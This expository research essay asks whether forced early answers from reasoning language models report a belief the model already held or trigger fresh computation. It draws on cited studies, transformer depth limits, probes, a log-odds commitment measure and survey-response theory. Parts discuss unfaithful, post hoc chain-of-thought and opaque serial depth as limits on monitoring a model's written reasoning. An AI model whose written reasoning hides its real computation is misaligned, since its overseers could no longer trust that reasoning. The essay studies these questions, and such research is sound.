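# Do Forced Early Answers Reveal a Language Model's Current Belief or Trigger New Computation?

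## How a model is made to answer early, and what it computes when it does

Many large language models now write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a question. In forced early answering, a researcher cuts this reasoning short, adds a few words that call for an immediate answer, and records the reply, called the forced answer. Researchers have collected forced answers from many points along the same chain of thought to track how the answer developed, and have used these records to judge whether the written steps matter and how many of them a model could skip. It is less clear whether a forced answer reports an estimate the model already had at the moment of the cut or one it worked out only in response to the added words.

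Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, give a case where the difference matters. They had the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve problem 68 of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the model reasoned to the end, it reached the correct answer, 46. They then took the first 256 tokens of that reasoning (a token is a word or a fragment of one), added a short suffix to elicit a boxed final answer, and let the model continue, and it answered 37. They repeated this every 64 tokens, and the model answered 37 at ten cuts in a row.

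In such an experiment, the model receives a prefix, which is the question plus the model's reasoning up to the cut, and a cue, which is whatever the researcher adds after it. If the model keeps its reasoning in a separate section, the cue often begins with an end-of-thinking marker, a special token that closes the section. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of cue on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The prefix was a multiple-choice question followed by some paragraphs of the model's reasoning, and the cue was the marker followed by `{"answer": "`. The model replied with one token, a letter from A to D, and little else would have made sense after the open quotation mark.

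### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in these experiments are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network, which then processes each position separately.

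An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, but never later ones. It then mixes the values from those positions, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. Software stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has already processed (the KV cache), so it only has to run the computation for each new token.

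After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again to get the next one.

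### The procedure

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual steps for making a model answer early, adapted from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

1. Let the model reason to the end, save the text, and divide the reasoning into steps R₁ to Rₙ. Datta and colleagues use sentences.
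2. Take the question and the reasoning up to step Rᵢ, exactly as the model wrote it.
3. Add the end-of-thinking marker and the opening of an answer.
4. Record the reply as Aᵢ.
5. Repeat for every i from 0 to n. A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all.

The saved text does not change throughout. Mo and colleagues point out that their cues never re-enter the reasoning, so asking more often cannot change it. The model produces each forced answer in a separate branch, which the researcher discards after recording the answer.

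Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of methods for ending reasoning early, write the same operation as a formula:

y⁽ᵗ⁾ ~ M( · | x, rₜ ∘ τ)

Here M is the model, x the question, rₜ the reasoning up to point t, τ the added cue, and ∘ means "followed by". The reply y⁽ᵗ⁾ is sampled from the model's distribution conditioned on x, rₜ and τ, so a forced answer always depends on the cue as well as the question and the reasoning.

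There are two common ways to take the reply. With a fixed set of options, a researcher can skip generation and read the scores of the allowed letters. Boppana and colleagues apply softmax to those four scores alone, which for option A gives

p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)],

where z is the score. These four numbers sum to one even if the model gave most of its probability to some other token, such as the start of a further sentence of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues guard against this to some extent. They chose the cues that most often drew a letter immediately, and they collected a letter's score only if it was among the 20 likeliest next tokens. For open questions the usual course is to let the model write a short reply and extract the answer from it.

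Studies space their cuts differently, and the spacing limits how precisely they can locate a change in the model's answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) cuts every 2,048 tokens, so an answer may settle almost 2,048 tokens before the first forced answer that shows it. Studies also differ in how they decode, and under sampling, two neighbouring forced answers can differ by chance. Nguyen and colleagues, who also cut reasoning at random places, fitted a baseline for decoding noise to estimate how many reversals from right to wrong would occur by chance alone.

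The model that answers need not be the one that wrote the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives each of 231 reasoning texts on arithmetic problems to three receiving models. In this design, a forced answer measures what the receiving model can get from the text. The paper also distinguishes whether a model can answer correctly when the reasoning is cut off at a given point from whether its answer stays correct at every later cutoff.

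| Study | Where it cuts | Cue | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | after each sentence | a follow-up question calling for the single most likely answer | probabilities of the options |
| Datta and colleagues | after each sentence | marker, then `{"answer": "` for options or `\boxed{` for numbers | most probable option or number |
| Boppana and colleagues | after each paragraph | marker, then `{"answer": "` (for DeepSeek-R1) | one token, temperature 0, with letter probabilities |
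| Mo and colleagues | every 64 tokens | suffix calling for a boxed answer | up to 32 tokens |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | after headings, sentences and arithmetic steps | one final-answer cue throughout | up to 16 tokens, greedy (64 at the end of the reasoning) |

### What the cue can and cannot change

Because the architecture lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the vectors at the prefix tokens depend on the prefix alone, so a cue placed after them doesn't change them. Researchers rely on this whenever they reuse the KV cache for a forced answer. Mo and colleagues calculate that reprocessing the prefix at every cut would instead take 11 to 53 times as many tokens as the model generates in its full answer. In problem 68, the cue therefore left everything the model had computed by token 256 unchanged, and any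 estimate it had formed by then was still there when it replied 37.

This guarantee holds only if the cue comes after an unchanged prefix. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) forces answers in two ways. One closes the model's own thinking block, adds "Answer:", and allows up to four tokens. The other opens a new chat request with thinking switched off, quotes the model's unfinished reasoning back to it, and allows up to 48 tokens for an answer and a confidence rating. In the new request, the same words follow different instructions, so the model recomputes all their vectors. The model is then answering after reading a transcript of its reasoning, rather than being interrupted in the middle of it.

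The cue's tokens add new computation. In a 36-layer model with an eight-token cue, each cue token passes through all 36 layers and can draw on the prefix's stored keys and values at each layer. This adds 8 × 36 = 288 token-layer steps after the cut.

These 288 steps run partly in parallel. At each layer, a position reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions, so information moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later token. The longest chain of dependent steps leading to the first answer token is therefore one pass through 36 layers, the same as for a single-token cue. The extra cue tokens allow more parallel computation without lengthening this chain. Boppana and colleagues describe forced answering as taking "a few extra forward passes", where a forward pass is one run through all the layers. That is a fair count of the total work, but the researcher fixes the words of the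 cue in advance, so nothing a late layer computes at one cue token reaches the early layers at the next.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between points where people can read its output. They count elementary operations within the layers, so their numbers are much larger than a layer count. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds only 20 operations to the bound. A longer prefix gives the model more text and stored results to draw on, but hardly any more depth before its next token.

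The bound also limits how much the cue can do with results that appear in later layers. A cue token can use layer 20's output at a prefix token only from its own layer 21 onwards. If an intermediate result first appears in the prefix at layer 20, the cue has 16 layers left to use it. That might be enough to copy an answer across, but it would not be enough for a long derivation.

Each token that the model writes itself adds sequential computation, because it carries the result of a full pass back to the first layer, where the next pass can start from it. In the 36-layer model, the first token of a reply comes after 36 layers in sequence, and the thirty-second after 32 × 36 = 1,152. The length of the reply therefore limits how much step-by-step work the model can do after the cut. Datta and colleagues keep this work small for numerical problems by using only questions with single-token answers.

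When replies are long and unconstrained, a model may keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker, deriving equations and checking alternatives in what should be its answer. Nguyen and colleagues call this "post-stop reasoning leakage." *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that models whose reasoning it cut very early compensated by reasoning in the answer section, unless it opened an answer box for them. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which gave only a final answer when instructed to. A long, unconstrained reply to an early cue is therefore weak evidence of what the model had worked out before the cut, since part of the reasoning may have moved into the reply.

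All this applies to standard transformers, which still make up most of the field. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a refined version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They find that among models with public weights, it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The limit would not apply to designs that feed hidden vectors from late layers back into early ones without writing a token in between.

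Some computation after the cut is therefore always new, and its maximum depth is known, but we cannot tell from the architecture what that computation does. An example from Lanham and colleagues shows the difficulty. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The question asks what percentage of the whole population owns at least four, and the correct option is D, 7.2%. The model's first two sentences of reasoning only restate the figures, and it multiplies them in the third. Suppose a model is cut off after the second sentence and answers D. Its vectors may have favoured D since it read the question, so that the computation at the cue tokens only had to retrieve the letter. Or that computation may have multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and matched the product to an option. The answer would be the same in both cases, and the limit on depth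 does not obviously rule out either.

### From a test of explanations to a reading of belief

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether a chain of thought faithfully explains the answer that follows it, not what the model believes partway through a problem. An explanation can be unfaithful because it is post hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was settled. They reasoned that if a model gives the same answer without the later steps, those steps did not produce the answer.

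They ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of reasoning per question, with an average length of four sentences. After each sentence, they cut the chain, asked the final question, and recorded how often the answer matched the one given after the complete chain. They summarized each task by the area over the resulting curve, which is large when the answers match only late in the chain. The area was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for the easier of two sets of school science questions. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the smallest areas.

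The measure did not always track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the area was the second largest of the eight, which means the answers often depended on the reasoning text.

Lanham and colleagues' test is informative about whether the answer depends on the written text, and for that purpose it hardly matters when the model arrives at its early answer. If the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 while processing the cue, it still did not need the third sentence to get to D. In places they go a little further, describing such reasoning as produced after the conclusion was "already inevitable". They also list as a key limitation that they had no separate way to find out the model's real internal reasoning.

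The stronger reading became more common as chains of thought got longer. Reasoning models can spend thousands of tokens on a question, and if the forced answer stops changing partway through, it seems the model could have stopped there. To save tokens, the early answer only has to be as good as the late one, wherever it came from. But some papers also make claims about what the model believes. Datta and colleagues write of the model's "internal belief", call the later text post-decision explanation, and say in their title that models decide early. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forces answers after an empty thinking block and concludes that the committed answer is "mostly pre-set", because the forced answer matches the model's usual one on 67% of test questions. The match does show that the reasoning text didn't change the answer on those questions, but it doesn't show whether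 the model computed that answer while reading the question or while reading the cue.

Boppana and colleagues used forced answers alongside probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. When both methods find the answer well before the written reasoning shows it, they say that the model has not revealed its current belief. They also note that a forced answer can draw on the activations of all the earlier text and combine them before the model replies. On one of the smaller models they tested, with 14 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's predictions did not. They suggest that the forced answer may rely too heavily on whatever the model is computing at that moment, producing something plausible that the model does not really believe. Mo and colleagues take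 that doubt much further, arguing that a cue elicits an answer, whereas others assume it reads out one the model already has.

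## What separates reporting an estimate from making one

Suppose a model is working out (17 × 6 + 45) / 3. It writes that 17 × 6 is 102 and that adding 45 makes 147. A researcher then cuts it off and adds "The final answer is", and the model correctly replies 49. Two different processes could produce this reply. The model's internal state may already have favoured 49 when it finished writing 147, so the cue only prompted the model to output it. Or the state may have held 147 and the instruction to divide by 3, and the model did the division while processing the cue.

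If the researcher instead interrupts the model before it has written anything, the model will still respond to the cue with a number, perhaps with little basis for it. That leaves three hypotheses about any forced answer. The stored-estimate hypothesis is that the model's state at the interruption already represents a preference among answers, which the cue leads it to report. The fresh-inference hypothesis is that the state contains only premises, and the model derives an answer from them after the cue. The placeholder hypothesis is that the model answers because it is prompted to, without having a settled preference.

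A model giving a crude placeholder would be unlikely to answer 49. It would more probably copy the last number written, 147. Such copying is a real risk, as *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a completed chain of thought tend to follow any explicit answer text in it rather than retrace the reasoning. Placeholders are harder to rule out with multiple-choice questions, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

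### Why the hypotheses overlap

A calculation can begin before the cut and finish after it. As the model writes 147, its vectors might favour numbers just under 50, or numbers ending in 9, without yet specifying 49, and the computation at the cue tokens would then complete the estimate. A stored preference can also be weak. If 49 is only slightly ahead of 51 at the cut, the computation at the cue tokens could determine which number the model gives, and it would be hard to say whether the model reported an estimate or made one.

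Fresh inference also becomes guessing gradually, with no obvious step at which a poor derivation turns into a placeholder. If the reasoning is cut off earlier, at 102, the model has two operations left and nowhere to write the result of the addition. It might do both correctly, or it might give a close answer, such as 48 or 50. Given only the question, it has three operations left. In the early-stopping tests of *The Last Word Often Wins*, forced answers from the question alone were right 1.5% of the time, and accuracy rose as more of the steps became available.

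A model that was trained on many examples of 147 / 3 = 49 may recall the result without dividing. This still counts as fresh inference here, because the fact was in the model's weights and not in its state when its reasoning was cut off.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses come apart once a researcher does more than read the reply. For the cut at 147, they predict roughly the following.

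| What the researcher does | Stored estimate | Fresh inference | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodes the prefix before adding a cue | finds 49, beyond what 147 and 3 explain | finds 147 and 3 but no separate 49 | finds no settled preference |
| Rewords the cue | 49 again | 49 again, if the new cue leaves room for the division | answer may follow the wording |
| Stops the cue from reading 147 and 3 | still 49, if another position holds it | loses 49 | no systematic change |
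| Changes any 49 in the earlier state to 52, leaving 147 and 3 alone | 52 | still 49 | no systematic change |
| Lets the model continue without a cue | usually 49 | usually 49 | often another answer |

Decoding seems the most direct test, since a cue can't alter the vectors at the prefix. But a decoder able to divide could get 49 from a state that held only the inputs, 147 and 3. To correct for this, Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, works out how accurate a decoder could be from copies of the inputs alone and counts only the accuracy above that level.

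A failure to find 49 would not settle the question either. Merin made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. At the last token of the prompt, a probe that used the differences between the ten copies identified that digit 79–88% of the time on average in three of the four models, and more often in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right at most 52% of the time after training on about 45,000 questions, where chance was 10%. So a digit copied from the question can be present but hard to read, and a computed 49 might be too.

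What a decoder finds also depends on where in the text it reads the model's state. Once the model has written "147 / 3 =", its state has to favour 49 because it will write 49 next. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated this signal from the final answer using puzzles with several named candidates. They read Qwen3.5-4B's state just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, in solutions that later reached the right one. A decoder trained to predict the next name was correct 97% of the time, against a baseline of 23%. One trained to predict the final answer was correct 22% of the time, barely above its baseline of 19%. The result was reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, where the final answer was much easier to decode. The model, task and decoder all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues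 could not say which caused the reversal.

Rewording the cue and letting the model continue mainly help to identify placeholder answers. They do little to show whether the model had already stored an answer or computed it in response to the cue, since a model that can divide 147 by 3 will get 49 under most wordings and also when allowed to continue. A mismatch between the forced and final answers is ambiguous too. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave a forced answer of 37 and later concluded 46, it may have held 37 and revised it, or it may never have held 37.

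The remaining tests, blocking access and altering the state, directly address whether an estimate was already stored or is newly inferred, but interpreting them requires considering where it might be stored. The model could have worked out 49 at the same token where it wrote 147. Blocking that token would then remove both the premise and the estimate, and the loss of 49 would wrongly look like evidence for new inference.

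The closest real counterpart to the 147 question uses small problems of the form A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, A = ?. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Before the model began its written reasoning, the best probes read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Once it was writing, the figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the model works out these values as it writes, rather than when it reads the problem.

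Merin used the same kind of problem to test what the model relies on when it has to answer directly, which is close to what happens after a cue. The problems came in pairs with the same answer but different values of B. For example, A = 1 + B with B = 3 + 2 gives 6, and so does A = 2 + B with B = 3 + 1. Five token positions lie between the equation for B and the token just before the answer. Merin replaced the model's whole state at those five positions, at every layer, with the state from the partner problem. If those positions had carried the value of B by itself, the model would now add the first problem's 1 to the partner's 4 and answer 5 instead of 6.

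This happened in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing the state at the digit where the two equations for B differ produced the predicted answer in 88–90%. The model evidently went back to the original digits, which it could still use as late as layer 22 of 28. That looks much more like fresh inference than reading out a stored B. In other pairs, whose answers differed, replacing the five positions gave the partner's answer about 8% of the time, so a weak early trace of the answer itself is still possible.

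The same model behaved differently on a question of fact. Merin gave it the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which it completes without ever writing the country. Replacing the part of the state that encodes the country, at the city's last token, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. The model had therefore identified the country while reading and then used it to answer. A decoder also identified the country at the prompt's last token 92–100% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there made no difference up to layer 20. A value can therefore be easy to decode at a position where the model doesn't use it.

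### Measuring when a preference settles

A forced answer doesn't show how strongly the model preferred it to the alternatives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured that preference at each token to find when it became stable. In their main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct has to determine whether the sum of four numbers is even by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

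At each token before the verdict, they calculate how probable each verdict would be if it came next. Write ξ for the model's state after the text so far. A wording y made of T tokens gets the score

S(y | ξ) = log p(y₁ | ξ) + log p(y₂ | ξ, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | ξ, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly those words. An answer can have several wordings, so the score S(a | ξ) of an answer a is the logarithm of their summed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues then project onto a finite answer set, meaning that they rescale the probabilities of the listed answers to sum to one and ignore everything else the model might write. With two answers, a single number captures the result:

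δ = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ).

This is the log-odds of yes against no, and the rescaled probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)). A δ of 0 is an even split, and a δ of 2 gives yes a probability of about 0.88. If the wordings of yes have a total probability of 0.08 and those of no have 0.01, the rescaled probability of yes is 0.08 / 0.09, or about 0.89, and δ is log 8, or about 2.1. This calculation leaves out the other 91% of the probability, most of which might belong to the next line of the template.

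The remaining definitions locate this preference in time. Answer onset is the first token at which a parser, a simple program that looks for the verdict, can identify the answer. Commitment is the earliest token before onset at which the model's eventual answer is ahead, |δ| is at least 2, and that answer stays ahead until onset. The lead time, called "lead" in the paper, is the number of tokens from commitment to onset. Nobody can identify commitment while the model is still writing, because the definition depends on later tokens.

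Zhang and colleagues show that, under greedy decoding, letting the model continue from each point and seeing what it concludes reveals nothing about its preference at that point. A model restarted anywhere on its own greedy path produces the same remaining tokens and reaches the same verdict. The conclusion would therefore be constant from the first token even if the model had no preference until the last line.

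On average, δ settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. The gap was shorter in a stricter replication, which used templates chosen so that the parser could read every output.

| Task | Mean lead, main run (tokens) | Mean lead, stricter run (tokens) | Simple stopping rule predicts the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Same task, prompt reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
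| Same task, answers "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

In the parity tasks, the median lead in the main run was only 9 or 10 tokens, and in the five-line template roughly ten tokens separate the end of the total from the word "yes". A typical commitment therefore falls at about the point where the model has written the total, which makes the leads less surprising, since a reader could already tell from the last digit whether the total is even. By the time three or four tokens remain, the model has probably written "even" or "odd". The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference, because δ usually favoured the eventual answer almost from the start.

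The last column comes from a rule that uses only past and present values of δ. It stops as soon as δ reaches 2 in size and the latest three signs agree, or all the signs so far if there are fewer than three. In the parity tasks it stopped within about the first token of the response, and its answer matched the final one about half the time, as a coin toss would. The model therefore put at least 88% on one of the two verdicts before it had done any of the sums, and Zhang and colleagues could not predict its conclusion from that verdict. This is what we would expect if the early answer were a confident placeholder. Rules tuned on other runs predicted between 89% and 100% of the final answers in the stricter replication, and most of these rules stopped only once the response was well under way.

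δ also follows what the model is going to say, whether or not it is true. In the comparison task the model settled on a wrong verdict in eight runs, on average 19 tokens before giving it.

What δ can't do is separate a stored estimate from fresh inference. If each answer has one wording, "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no", both scores contain the same probability for "Verdict:", and it cancels in the subtraction. That leaves

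δ = log p(yes | ξ, "Verdict:") − log p(no | ξ, "Verdict:").

A researcher would get the same result by cutting the text at that point, adding "Verdict:" as a cue, and comparing the scores of "yes" and "no". The model processes the added words before it reaches either reply, so it has the same chance to compute something new.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the model's state before adding any words. Within each version of the parity task, a linear readout of the last token's vector at layer 21 predicted δ closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, so the information behind δ is largely present before scoring begins. But the readout might be detecting the premises, such as whether the last digit of the total is odd. Its correlation also fell to 0.44 on a prompt format it had not been trained on.

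They then tried to change the preference by adding a vector to the residual stream at the last token. The strongest version, at layer 24, moved δ in the intended direction in 68% of states, but the average shift was only 0.115, compared with an average distance of about 2.58 from an even split. At that distance, the shift lowers the favoured answer's probability from 93.0% to 92.2%. The leading answer changed in 1.6% of states, and none of the final answers they checked changed. They take this as evidence that δ responds to local changes in the state, but don't claim to have found what controls the answer. Such a small shift could hardly have changed the answer even if the model had stored an estimate, so the unchanged answers aren't evidence against a stored estimate.

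Zhang and colleagues decline to call δ a belief independent of wording. Its value depends on which phrases they score and on how long those phrases are, since they use total probabilities rather than per-token averages. They compared bare labels such as "yes" with full phrases such as "Final answer = yes". The two versions of δ correlated at 0.99 or higher in every task, but the preferred answer differed between them in 11% of states with the reworded prompt and in 8% with "affirmative" and "negative". In those states, the preference was probably either close to a tie or not about parity.

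### Having a belief and being ready to form one

δ describes what the model would say if the verdict came next, which makes it a measure of a disposition. Philosophers have a distinction that fits the problem well. The title of a 1994 paper by Robert Audi, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, names both sides of it. A person with a dispositional belief already has the belief but isn't thinking about it. A person with a disposition to believe doesn't have it yet and would form it if the question came up.

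The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this, but he believes it all the time. On a common view of memory, Harry stores a representation of the belief and retrieves it when he needs it. A model retrieves a stored estimate of 49 in much the same way, but if it has only 147 and the instruction to divide, it is only ready to compute 49.

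The distinction between reporting an estimate and making one is less clear for beliefs that nobody stores separately. You presumably believe that the number of planets is less than 9, less than 10, less than 11 and so on, but your memory probably doesn't hold an entry for each. The Encyclopedia describes a proposal, which it traces to Daniel Dennett, that we implicitly believe what we can swiftly derive from something we store explicitly. By that standard, a model that has 147 and 3 might already count as implicitly believing that their quotient is 49, even if no vector encodes 49, and working it out when asked would then be a way of reporting a belief.

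As the entry points out, swiftness is a matter of degree, so the proposal gives no sharp line between what someone implicitly believes and what they could merely work out. With a transformer, we can at least measure how much computation an answer takes. Getting from 147 to the first digit of the answer takes no more than one pass through the layers after the cut, while a long problem may need hundreds of written tokens. But we can't tell from the number of layers where belief stops. Experiments can in principle settle whether the state encodes 49 before the cue, but whether the model believed 49 depends partly on how strictly we define belief.

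The analogy also leaves out most of what a belief does. Someone who believes something tends to be surprised when it turns out false, to accept what follows from it, and to act on it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people also take their beliefs as given when they reason about other things. A forced answer tests only whether the model will state the number. If the model has settled on 49, it should also use 49 when a later step calls for it, rather than redo the division or reach a different number. Researchers usually discard the branch with the forced answer, so they don't see whether the model does this. It is a separate question how much of this behavior we should require before attributing beliefs to a model.

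The distinction also leaves out placeholder answers. A person who blurts out a number when pressed has not revealed a belief and may not have formed one. A high probability doesn't make such an answer a belief. The Stanford entry describes someone with a ticket in a fair lottery who is 99.99% confident of losing but still regards the outcome as open. Many people find it natural to say that this person doesn't believe the ticket will lose. The 88% preferences at the start of the parity task seem even weaker grounds for attributing a belief to the model, because they didn't predict its own conclusion.

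### The same problem in opinion surveys

Political scientists faced a version of this question decades ago, when they found that people's survey answers were much less stable than anyone had assumed. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites interviews in which the same people answered the same questions six months apart. Only 45–55% gave the same answer twice, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Answers also depended on which questions came first. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure was 73%.

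The explanations on offer were close to the three hypotheses about forced answers. One school held that people have stable "true attitudes", which surveys measure with a lot of error. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion and politely choose an option almost at random, which is the placeholder hypothesis applied to voters. Zaller and Feldman proposed that people construct an answer on the spot from what they call considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. They state the theory as three axioms:

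1. Most people have opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, with recent ones more likely to.

One respondent, a teacher, called for more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. On this account, the teacher's answers could change without any change in underlying views, because different considerations happened to come to mind in each interview.

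The axiom about recency applies well to language models. Boppana and colleagues make nearly the same point when they suggest that a forced answer may lean too heavily on whatever the model is computing at that moment. A model halfway through checking an alternative may base its answer on that alternative, much as people based their answers on the question about American reporters.

The axiom about opposing considerations carries over to matters of judgement and to multiple-choice problems where the model has found points for two options, but not to 147 / 3, where the premises support only one answer. In a survey, an answer that stays the same over months and across changes of wording is some evidence that the person already had an attitude. A stable answer in arithmetic is weaker evidence that the model already had one, because it could divide from scratch under ten different cues and get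 49 every time. Repeating the same cue is even less informative, since greedy decoding returns the same reply to the same text however the model arrived at it.

Model researchers have an advantage over survey researchers in testing causes. Zaller and Feldman asked some respondents, just after they answered, what had been going through their minds, and these remarks had an average correlation of 0.70 with the answers. That fits their theory, but they acknowledge it doesn't prove that the thoughts produced the answers. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park think people typically recall attitudes they formed earlier, which is the stored-estimate hypothesis. An interviewer can't replace one consideration in a respondent's memory and ask again, but Merin could do something very similar to Qwen2.5-7B.

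Survey designers usually let people decline to take a position. The question on relations with Russia ended with "or haven't you thought about this?", and in January 1980 about 9% of respondents gave no position. About 17% gave none on a similar question about government services. A cue that ends in an open quotation mark after "answer" gives the model no such option, so some recorded early answers may come from states in which the model would have declined to answer if it could.

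## Forced answers taken at successive points in the reasoning

A single forced answer could be a stored estimate, a fresh inference or a guess, so researchers often force an answer after every sentence and track how the answers change. If a model's answer varies for twenty sentences and then stays the same for the next hundred, a natural interpretation is that the model settled on an answer around sentence twenty.

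*STEP* (2026), which scores reasoning one step at a time, adds "Final Answer:" to each prefix and treats the resulting distribution as the model's "implicit preference". Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) use a similar procedure in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* but write that it measures "which answer is available, not when the model decided".

### Answer trajectories and the last switch

Datta and colleagues call the series A₀ to Aₙ an answer trajectory, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch is the final place where neighbouring answers differ:

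t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. They also count brief flips, in which the answer changes for at most three sentences and then changes back. The trajectory C, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D has three switches and one brief flip (to B), and its last switch comes between A₅ and A₆.

A single late flip can put the last switch close to the end of the reasoning. To prevent this, Datta and colleagues also compute a smoothed trajectory, in which a new answer counts only after it has appeared several times in a row. If the answer must appear three times in a row, smoothing removes B from the example and leaves one switch, to D, at A₈.

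The experiments used 500 numerical problems and 1,000 questions for each of three other tasks. In one of those three tasks, the answer is a query for a search tool, and in another it is the name of the tool the model would use. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the raw figure before the smoothed one.

| Task | Answer never changes | Switches per trace | Brief flips per trace | Tokens after last switch |
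|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 | 555 / 867 |
| Numerical answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 | 647 / 856 |

Datta and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both numbers seem to come from the smoothed trajectories. The average share of queries with a change, weighted by the number of questions, is 31% with smoothing and 37% without. The four token counts average 756 with smoothing and 549 without.

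The 32% also combines very different tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer at least once on about four in five numerical problems. GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort changed its answer on 92% of these problems.

The token counts evidently leave out traces whose answer never changed. In those traces, all the reasoning comes after A₀, so including them would put nearly all the tool-selection reasoning after the last switch, but the reported share is 41%. The smoothed tool-selection average may therefore be based on only about a dozen traces.

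When the answer did change, the last switch typically came somewhat past the midpoint of the reasoning. In the raw trajectories, 36% of the reasoning came after it on multiple-choice questions and 43% on numerical problems. The claim that models "decide early" therefore depends heavily on the traces with no switch at all. In those, the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, but it could have worked that answer out while reading the cue.

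Stopping Qwen3-4B before it wrote any reasoning reduced its accuracy by 60 percentage points on numerical problems, compared with 15 on multiple choice. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the last one. Using the probe still saved 836 of about 2,030 reasoning tokens per numerical problem and reduced accuracy by 2.6 points.

### What the brief flips and the temperature mean

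Datta and colleagues regard brief flips as local instability that is unlikely to reflect a change in the model's decision. But this assumes the model has a decision that persists through the flips, which the trajectory was supposed to show. In an average trace, the answer changed and changed back two or three times, which shouldn't happen if the model had settled on an answer and the cue only revealed it. On three harder sets of questions, traces averaged between six and seven flips.

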